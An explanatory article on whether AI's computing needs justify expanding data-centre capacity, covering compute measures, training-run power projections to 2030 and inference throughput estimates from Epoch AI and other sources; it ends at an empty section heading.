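# Do AI's computing needs justify a large expansion of data-centre capacity, and what happens if capacity falls short?

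## What is data-centre capacity, and what counts as a shortfall?

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of chips made for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. The chips sit in servers mounted in racks, and fast network links join the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one job. Other equipment distributes electric power and removes heat. Nvidia supplies most of the chips, which are graphics processing units (GPUs). Google and Amazon design their own, called the TPU and Trainium respectively. A site's capacity is the electric power it can supply, which operators quote in megawatts or gigawatts (one gigawatt is a thousand megawatts).

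Most of these chips belong to hyperscalers, which are very large cloud and data-centre owners such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable AI models, rent nearly all of theirs. Most public estimates of the build-up come from Epoch AI, a research institute that pieces them together from company accounts, chip specifications and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put that year's capital spending on AI chips and data centres at an annualised rate of close to $1 trillion. The companies justify this spending by arguing that training, research and everyday use of AI need far more computing power than exists. People on both sides of that argument quote figures in different units, so the units need explaining before the figures can be compared.

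### What the computing is for

"Compute" means both the computing work that AI requires and the chips available to do it. Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training produces a particular model by processing a vast body of text and other data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. Experiments are the rest of the research work, such as running smaller trials, generating synthetic data and training models that are never released to the public. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks, and it continues for as long as people use the model.

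Final training runs for released models take a small part of AI developers' spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 9.6 percent of it on these final runs. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research compute when they listed on the stock exchange. Final runs probably make up a somewhat larger share of the computation performed than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than large training runs do.

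OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it divided its research compute as it did in 2024, the training runs behind released models used roughly a twentieth of the company's total. A developer can move much of its capacity from one use to another, though some chips suit some jobs better than others. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, describes training on premium hardware and serving high-volume requests on cheaper machines.

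### FLOP, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Researchers state the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that saves time and memory. At that speed, it would complete about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations in a day. Chips run much slower than this in practice. Denain and Wu assume that the main phase of training at the two Chinese developers reached 15 to 35 percent of their chips' peak speed.

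AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, multiplying the number of each type of chip by its peak 8-bit speed relative to the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. One Amazon Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100-equivalent.

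H100-equivalents are calculated from chips' specifications on paper and leave out how quickly chips read from memory and exchange data, which matters a great deal for inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore understate how fast capacity for such work has grown.

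Gigawatts cause more confusion, because published figures for the same chips can differ by a factor of two or more. Some people count only the chips' rated maximum power. Others count all the IT equipment, which adds the rest of each server, the network and storage, and others count the whole facility, including cooling and electrical losses. The table shows the power for two Nvidia chips counted in each of these ways, using figures mainly from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The whole-facility figures are IT power multiplied by 1.1 to 1.7, the range of overhead that Epoch AI allows for.

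| Power per chip | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone, rated maximum | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| With its share of the server | 1,275 W | 1,833 W |
| With all IT equipment | 1,453 W | 2,090 W |
| Whole facility | about 1,600–2,470 W | about 2,300–3,550 W |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power | about 690 | about 1,210 |

Estimates of the world total show the same spread. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the power draw of all the AI chips it had counted at over 10 gigawatts. A separate Epoch AI estimate, for chips sold through the end of 2025, is about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak electricity demand of New York State. Most of the difference arises because the higher figure includes a multiplier of 2.5 to convert the chips' rated power into the power of whole facilities. Elsewhere Epoch AI uses a rougher factor of two, which would reduce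 the 30 gigawatts to about 24. All of these figures are maximum ratings, so actual consumption is lower and varies with the chips' workload.

### Converting OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

Friar gives OpenAI's capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, without specifying whether these figures are for IT power or total facility power. Epoch AI estimates a 90 percent chance that they are for IT power, partly because the industry usually quotes IT power and partly because, if they were for facility power, OpenAI's fleet would be surprisingly small, at just over a million H100-equivalents.

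The conversion then depends on which chips the power feeds. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the company's additions each year mirror what Nvidia sold, after a short delay. For the end of 2025 this gives about 1.48 chips of the older Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) for every chip of the newer Blackwell generation. Treating the Blackwell chips as GB200s, each worth 2.53 H100s, the sum runs as follows:

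- Power: 1.48 × 1,453 W + 2,090 W ≈ 4,240 W
- Compute: 1.48 + 2.53 ≈ 4.0 H100-equivalents
- Compute per megawatt: about 945 H100-equivalents
- OpenAI's total: 1,900 MW × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's full model also includes some still older chips and allows for rounding and error in OpenAI's figure. Its estimate is 1.74 million, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second method divides OpenAI's reported 2025 spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion, by rental prices of the time, which gives 1.64 million. The agreement is reassuring because the spending method does not use the power figure. The two methods agree less closely for a year earlier, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000.

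Growth in gigawatts understates growth in computing, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's power capacity rose 9.5-fold, while its compute, measured in H100-equivalents, rose about 17-fold. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers* series, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for IT power every ten.

### How much AI compute exists, and how fast it grows

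Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, three times the total a year earlier. Its January 2026 count was lower, at more than 15 million, but relied on Nvidia accounts that ended in October 2025.

Both numbers are estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes each quarter's revenue from AI chips, splits it by chip model and divides by estimated prices. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. Most estimates in the database have an uncertainty range whose upper end is about twice the lower end, and the figures for Amazon's chips are the least certain.

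Epoch AI has published two growth rates for computing capacity, which differ because they cover different periods. In January 2026 it reported growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval from 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026 it reported growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The January headline refers to total available capacity, but Epoch AI fitted both trends to the amount of compute sold in each quarter, so both rates describe new additions. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for the H100, and only the January average includes that year. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5 times averages about 3.3 times a year. This is only a rough check because the January trend also covers 2022, but it suggests that the two estimates are compatible and that growth slowed after 2023.

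It is unclear whether growth has slowed further. Epoch AI found some sign of a slowdown in October, but it was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next chips, called Rubin, but had booked no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter.

The stock of chips grows at a slightly different rate from the yearly additions to it. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, buyers added about 13 million that year. Adding 2.5 times as many in 2026, or about 33 million, would bring the total to roughly 50 million, 2.7 times the year before. This is an extrapolation, but it is close to the 2.6-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's November figures. It is also consistent with deliveries of Google's TPU, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, against about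 0.8 million in the same quarter of 2025.

### From sale to operation

A chip that someone has bought may not yet be running. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* documentation, Nvidia and other vendors record revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The finished servers still have to reach a data centre, where technicians install and connect them. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by late that year. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months after the servers had arrived.

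Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters from a chip's sale to its use. The lag matters because the industry is growing so fast that a large part of the stock is only months old. If the lag is one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then; if it is two quarters, about 12 million were. The estimates differ this much because outsiders know little about the delays, and Epoch AI acknowledges that detailed evidence is lacking. A lasting blockage would eventually reduce sales too, because customers would stop paying for chips they could not install.

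Mixing these measures leads to mistakes. Dividing OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts by the world's 30 gives a share of about 6 percent, but the 1.9 is probably IT power for running chips, while the 30 is facility power for every chip sold. In H100-equivalents, with a lag of one quarter, the share is about 11 percent.

### Three senses of shortfall

When people say that AI is short of capacity, they may mean that buyers want more compute at current prices than sellers can supply, which we can check using rental prices and waiting lists. They may mean that owners have finished less capacity than they planned, which we can check by comparing announced sites with completed ones. Or they may mean that capacity is growing more slowly than it used to, which we can check using several years of chip sales.

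A hypothetical region has 100 megawatts of AI capacity, which has tripled every year. Owners plan to have 300 megawatts next year and finish all of it, but customers want 400 at the current rental price. Capacity matches both the plan and the trend, yet it is 100 megawatts short of demand. If the price then rises until customers want only 300, the shortage disappears without any new chips, but customers who were priced out go without. The following year, owners plan to have 900 megawatts but finish only 600, and customers want 500. Capacity is now below both the plan and the trend, yet a sixth of it is idle.

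The real market in early 2026 looked much like the region's first year. Buyers were short of compute during one of the fastest expansions on record. The world's AI compute had just tripled, yet by May the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. That month, a study listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page found that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

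Capacity can also fall below the past growth trend even if a company meets its plan in full. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. Epoch AI points out that 12 gigawatts, for example, would mean growth of 2.5 times a year from the end of 2025, compared with roughly threefold growth in each of the two years before.

Missed plans are also hard to interpret because, as Friar writes, OpenAI commits capital in stages, in response to signs of demand. An unfinished site may therefore mean that the builder could not get power or chips, or that it no longer wanted them. Claims that growth has slowed depend on the years chosen for comparison. Growth of 2.5 times a year falls short of the 3.3 times in Epoch AI's January estimate, but not of the growth recorded since 2024.

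## How much computing power does developing a frontier model take?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, expect each generation to need several times the compute of the last. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Two years later xAI (now SpaceXAI) used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate. If this growth continued to 2030, a single training run would need the output of several large power stations.

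### Scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Researchers measure progress by the loss, which is the model's prediction error on text it has not seen. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and parameters. The programming podcast CoRecursive reproduces their plots. For compute, the relation is

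loss = A × C⁻ᵇ

where C is training compute, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller runs. The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, for illustration, cutting the loss by a tenth takes about 8 times the compute, and cutting it by another tenth takes 8 times as much again, or 68 times the original amount. What matters is the ratio of new compute to old, so a developer that adds the same number of chips every year gets less from each addition. This is the core of the argument that model development needs fast-growing capacity.

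A lower loss is only useful if it leads to a better model. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that loss does not account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Kaplan was responding to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from those data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

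The acceleration is good evidence that pretraining can still improve, but weaker evidence for building more data centres. If compute grows steadily and methods stay the same, a power law predicts that loss will fall slightly less each year. Something else must therefore have changed, such as a jump in compute, better data or better methods, and we can't distinguish between these from the loss figures alone.

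### How fast training compute grows

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, with a 90 percent interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates a factor of 5 a year for language models since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months and a rise of about 10,000-fold over the period. Most of the growth has come from using more chips at once, and the rest from longer training runs and faster chips.

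The evidence for the most recent part of this trend is thin because developers now disclose little about their largest models. Outsiders can calculate the FLOP when a developer publishes the number of parameters and the amount of training data, but otherwise they have to infer it. For example, Epoch AI estimated the compute for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores, and marks the result as low-precision. EPRI's figure for GPT-4.5 comes from OpenAI's remark that the model represented a new order of magnitude of compute.

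If training compute has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest training run of late 2026 would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts a 2026 frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and a 2028 model at 2 × 10²⁸, which implies growth of just under fourfold a year. These figures are one forum author's inference, but they suggest that the trend may have slowed in 2025 and 2026, which no one outside the companies can confirm.

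Growth in training compute has been interrupted at least once. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, successive GPT models had each used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining in 2025. OpenAI used far less. Its previous large model, GPT-4.5, had disappointed, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Scaling laws predict that a larger run will lower the loss, but OpenAI evidently decided in 2025 that a larger run was not the best use of its chips.

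### The power of a training run

The average power that a run needs follows from four quantities:

power = total FLOP ÷ (duration in seconds × FLOP achieved per joule) × facility overhead

Dividing total FLOP by duration gives the required computing speed. Dividing that speed by the chips' FLOP per joule gives their power use in watts, since a watt is one joule per second. The overhead then adds the power used for cooling and lost in electrical equipment.

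Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a useful example because Meta disclosed the details of its training run. The run took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. Each chip therefore averaged 4.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 40 percent of the H100's peak speed at the 16-bit precision Meta used. At 1,453 watts of IT power per chip, that is about 2.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule.

In 2024 Epoch AI scaled this example up to a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. It assumed that chips would become 4 times as energy-efficient, that a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last 3 times as long. The table applies the formula to both cases, using Llama's overhead of 1.17 and 40 percent of peak speed.

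| | Llama 3.1 405B | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 72 days | 216 days |
| FLOP per second | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² |
| FLOP achieved per joule of IT power | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| IT power | 23 MW | 4.8 GW |
| Facility power | 27 MW | 5.7 GW |

Epoch AI rounds the last figure to 6 gigawatts. The run is 5,000 times as large as Llama's but needs only about 200 times the power. Both figures assume that the equipment draws its rated maximum, so they describe the capacity a developer must have available. Actual consumption would be somewhat lower.

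The doubling from 8-bit arithmetic is the least certain of these assumptions. EPRI accepts it as the theoretical gain but warns that lower precision may make training less effective or reduce chip utilisation.

Chips in operation in 2026 allow a check on the efficiency figure. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists a peak speed of 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second for SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, on 946 megawatts of IT power. At 40 percent of peak, that is 9.3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, so efficiency would have to rise another 2.4-fold by 2030. This requires gains of roughly 25 percent a year, slightly below the historical range of 26 to 40 percent that EPRI reports. If efficiency stopped improving, the same run would need nearly 14 gigawatts. (In November Epoch AI gave the site's capacity as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, up from 1.1 million in August. With the higher number and unchanged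 power, the requirement would be about 10 gigawatts.)

### Projections to 2030

The calculation above comes from *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 Epoch AI study of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. The study estimated how much of each input would be available by 2030 and how large a training run that amount would allow.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
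|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computation | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last row reflects the minimum time each training step takes, no matter how many chips share the work. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips. It did not examine whether anyone would want to pay for such a run.

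Some of the study's estimates already look cautious. Its central estimate was that about 30 gigawatts would be available for AI data centres in the United States in 2030, but a year later Epoch AI and EPRI considered more than 50 plausible. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would pass 400 million in early 2029. The outlook for training data is worse. According to *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, developers could exhaust the public stock of human-written text before 2027. Epoch AI expects images, video and synthetic data to fill the gap, but acknowledges that the benefits of synthetic data may prove narrow.

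The 2025 white paper calculated annual growth in training power by dividing growth in training compute by growth in run length and in energy efficiency. Past rates give 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3 times a year. For the forecast, EPRI kept compute growing 4.2-fold a year, assumed that efficiency would improve by 33 to 52 percent a year, and lowered growth in run length to 10 to 20 percent. Epoch AI and EPRI combined this with the historical trend in power and projected that power would grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, with the largest run drawing 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030.

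EPRI acknowledges that the inputs to this calculation are not independent. A developer that cannot lengthen its training runs any further might buy chips faster, as the upper projection assumes, or might settle for less compute. Developers might also use better chips to do larger runs rather than to cut power use.

Run length also explains a discrepancy between the projections. *AI in 2030* projects that a run of 10²⁹ FLOP will need about 10 gigawatts, while the 2024 study estimated that 6 gigawatts would be enough for twice the computation. The 2024 study assumed a run of about seven months, but Epoch AI cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. With a 60-day run and the same efficiency as before, the formula gives 10 gigawatts for 10²⁹ FLOP.

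### The largest sites in late 2026

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. The 4-to-16-gigawatt projection is for total facility power, so the IT figures must be multiplied by 1.2 to 1.4 to include overhead. That puts the two largest sites at about 1.2 and 1.3 gigawatts. The projected range is therefore about three to twelve times the power of the largest site in late 2026.

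The lower end, 4 gigawatts, looks attainable by 2030. The biggest site that Epoch AI expects by 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 2.7 gigawatts for the whole facility. It would have to grow by another half to reach 4 gigawatts, while 16 gigawatts would take six campuses of Fairwater's size. Known plans also fall short of the recent trend. The record for IT power has been doubling every ten months, which would bring it close to 4 gigawatts by the time Fairwater is complete. But Epoch AI counts only projects that have broken ground, so it may be missing sites that developers could still finish by then.

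A site's capacity is also only an upper bound on the size of the training runs it hosts, because several users may share it. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2. If one company used the whole site for 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed, it could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is 15 times Grok 4's total and more than the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the fivefold trend implies for late 2026, so the size of individual sites does not yet limit training runs.

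### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

A developer could avoid building larger sites by making each training run longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which has let developers do more computation with the same chips.

Economics limits how long a training run should last. If a developer wants a model ready on a fixed date, a longer run has to start earlier, with older methods and chips. Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve about threefold a year and that chips' performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so starting a year earlier reduces what each dollar achieves by a factor of about 4.05. For a given budget, the useful output of a run lasting T years is proportional to T ÷ 4.05ᵀ, which is greatest when T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the growth rates, the 90 percent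 interval is 6 to 14 months.

By the same formula, a four-month run achieves about 80 percent as much as a run of the optimal 8.6 months, and it frees the chips for other work in about half the time. That may be why developers have stopped well short of 8.6 months, if the reports of two-month runs are right. But in August 2025 EPRI put the length of training runs at more than 100 days, so the current length is uncertain.

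If the earlier trend continued, training runs would reach the limit on their length around May 2027. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Once runs stopped getting longer, compute could keep growing fourfold a year only if clusters became four times as fast each year, rather than the 2.9 times needed when run length grows 1.4-fold a year.

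### Training across several sites

Developers can also divide a run between data centres. Each site usually holds a copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data, and the sites regularly exchange the resulting changes to the parameters. Google trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre, and EPRI reports that developers have synchronised sites 15 to 50 miles apart. The 2024 study found that network links would probably be a smaller obstacle than power. Links of 4 to 20 petabits per second, which Epoch AI considered in line with existing trends, would support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP or more.

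Dividing a training run between sites weakens the case for any particular giant campus. Two sites of Fairwater's planned size would together supply 5.4 gigawatts, nearly enough for the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run, and they could draw on different grids. Dividing the run barely weakens the case for expansion as a whole, because the total number of chips and the total power stay about the same. The developer must also protect the model's parameters from theft at more sites.

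### Everything besides the final run

All these projections describe the final training run, which takes only a small part of a developer's research compute. The evidence for this from MiniMax and Z.ai is partly indirect, because their stock-market filings disclosed only total spending on research compute, which over roughly a year was $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. Denain and Wu estimated how much of that went on the final runs. They divided each model's training FLOP by the speed the chips probably achieved to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

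MiniMax's share, 22.6 percent, depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes research for those models. Even with these uncertainties, final runs are clearly a minority of the spending at both companies.

It is harder to say how much of the remaining research is necessary. A company behind the frontier can copy what has worked for others, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

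Reinforcement learning further increases the compute needed. In this stage the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training software strengthens whatever led to good grades. A small set of problems can use a lot of compute. *AI in 2030* estimates that the Chinese developer DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written data into trillions of generated tokens for its R1 model. The report also cites a 2025 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the stages after pretraining could soon use as much compute as pretraining.

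FLOP counts understate reinforcement learning's demand for chips, because generating attempts uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume in their main text that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of peak speed during reinforcement learning, but in their appendix they assume 1 to 10 percent. At 10 percent, a reinforcement learning stage with as many FLOP as pretraining would take four times as many chip-hours as pretraining at 40 percent. But the work is easy to spread across sites, since different data centres can generate attempts separately.

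The capacity one developer would need for research in 2030 therefore depends on how much computing it does besides the final training run. The 2024 study assumed that a company could devote 80 percent of its capacity to a large run when the run began. A 5.7-gigawatt run would then imply about 7 gigawatts in total. If the run instead accounted for a tenth of the year's research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the company would need more than 30 gigawatts, averaged over the year. That is nearly a third of the 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI and EPRI consider plausible for all AI worldwide in 2030. Several companies could not all do this, so final runs will either take a larger share of research compute or be smaller than they would be if the trend continued.

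Total chip supply also limits how fast training runs can grow. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, while sales of new computing capacity have grown only 2.5-fold. Runs could outgrow supply because they started small. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run occupied about 2.5 percent of the world's installed capacity. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 80 percent after five years. The leading developers have also expanded faster than the industry by taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI argues that once these developers hold most of the chips, their growth will depend on total chip production, and that keeping up the past pace would require the whole industry to build faster than it does now.

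## How much capacity does running AI for its users take?

Serving users already takes about half of OpenAI's compute. The capacity needed depends on how many tokens people want and how many a chip can produce. In Epoch AI's main estimate, a chip's output varies 40-fold with the amount of text the model has to read before it answers.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the prompt together. For each token, they compute numbers that will be used to process later tokens, and store these numbers in a part of memory called the KV cache. In the second stage, called decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

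A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory before it can do arithmetic with them. During prefill, it fetches each parameter once and applies it to thousands of prompt tokens, so arithmetic speed limits this stage. During decoding, it fetches the parameters again for every token of the answer, along with the whole KV cache, and does little arithmetic with them each time. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and the processing units, therefore limits decoding.

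Providers therefore serve many users in one batch, so that one pass through the parameters produces a token for each user. This works well when conversations are short. But each user has a separate KV cache that grows with the conversation, and batching does not reduce the time it takes to read each cache.

### What one rack can produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses these facts to estimate how many tokens the newest chips could produce. It assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are used for each token. At 4 bits each, the parameters occupy 500 gigabytes. The main example is a rack of 72 GB200 chips, which each second can perform 7.2 × 10¹⁷ 4-bit operations and move 576 terabytes of data. Each request is assumed to have a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, slightly more than the average on OpenRouter,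 a service that passes requests to many models.

For each stage, Epoch AI takes the larger of two times:

time = larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

If the rack serves B users at once, the times in milliseconds are as follows.

| | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Writing the answers | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |
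| Total | 1.5 × B | 869 + 0.5 × B |

Processing each prompt token takes two operations per active parameter, or 64 billion operations, so an 8,000-token prompt takes about 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, brings this to about 1 millisecond. Moving the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters takes 0.868 milliseconds and must be repeated for each token of the answer, so for a 1,000-token answer it takes 868 milliseconds. Each user's KV cache, about 0.28 gigabytes, adds another 0.5 milliseconds over the whole answer.

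The article derives a time of 0.3 milliseconds per user for the arithmetic needed to write an answer, but uses 0.5 milliseconds when adding up the total. The table uses 0.5. With 0.3, the rack's calculated maximum output would be about 15 percent higher.

The rack can overlap the two kinds of work by starting on the next prompts while it waits for data for the current answers. A full cycle then takes as long as the larger of the two totals, and output per second is 1,000 × B divided by that time. With 100 users, the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. At 869 users, the two totals are equal and output reaches 667,000 tokens a second. Adding users beyond that makes everyone wait longer without increasing output.

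Providers can reach this maximum with smaller batches by using speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When Epoch AI accounts for this and models attention in more detail, it gives the rack's theoretical output as 610,000 tokens a second in one place and 640,000 in another.

Real racks are slower, so Epoch AI corrected its figures using 111 test runs of a nearly identical model, Kimi K2.5. The runs came from InferenceX, a public benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They were best matched by assuming that chips reach 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lower the estimate of the rack's output to about 400,000 tokens a second.

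### From one rack to the world

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and about 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks, which together made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calculated their combined output for three prompt lengths, each with a 1,000-token answer. The number of simultaneous users in the table assumes that each user receives 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI considers the slowest acceptable speed. The last column divides world output by 48,000 racks and assumes that each rack uses 150 kilowatts of IT power, the figure for the GB200.

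| Prompt length | World output, tokens per second | Simultaneous users | IT power for 1 billion output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 0.4 GW |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 1.2 GW |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 14 GW |

The first row resembles ordinary chat. The others represent agents, which carry a growing record of files, commands and results from one step to the next. Agentic coding requests average about 25,000 tokens of input, and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

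An output token at the end of a 128,000-token prompt takes 40 times as much capacity as one at the end of an 8,000-token prompt, partly because there is more input to process. With 25,000-token prompts, the racks still process about 156 billion input and output tokens a second, compared with 180 billion for 8,000-token prompts, but a much smaller share of them is output. At 128,000 tokens, the total drops to about 65 billion a second because the work of attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. Memory also becomes scarce. A 128,000-token KV cache takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so a GB200 rack has room for roughly 2,900 of them, compared with 46,000 at 8,000 tokens.

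The long-prompt figure is probably too low for real agents, because Epoch AI treats every request as new. At each step an agent resends mostly the same text, so a provider that has kept the KV cache needs to process only the additions. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), introducing an agentic coding benchmark for SemiAnalysis, report that over 95 percent of cache lookups succeed. With so little left to process, memory bandwidth would become the main limit. At 30 percent of its rated bandwidth, a rack that reads 4.5 gigabytes per output token can produce about 38,000 tokens a second, nearly four times the roughly 10,000 implied by the last row of the table. Speculative decoding could raise this further.

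The design of the model matters too. In September 2026 Epoch AI measured how long four models took to begin answering as prompts grew longer. The delay grew with the square of the prompt's length for two versions of GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Delay is only a rough guide to how much computing a model uses, but the result suggests that the extra computing needed for long prompts differs a good deal between developers.

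Long agentic tasks now dominate inference traffic, according to Quilici and colleagues. NVIDIA, citing OpenRouter, reports that programming rose from 11 percent of AI queries to about 50 percent within a year. The lower two rows of the table are therefore a better guide to current needs than the first row.

### How many tokens people want

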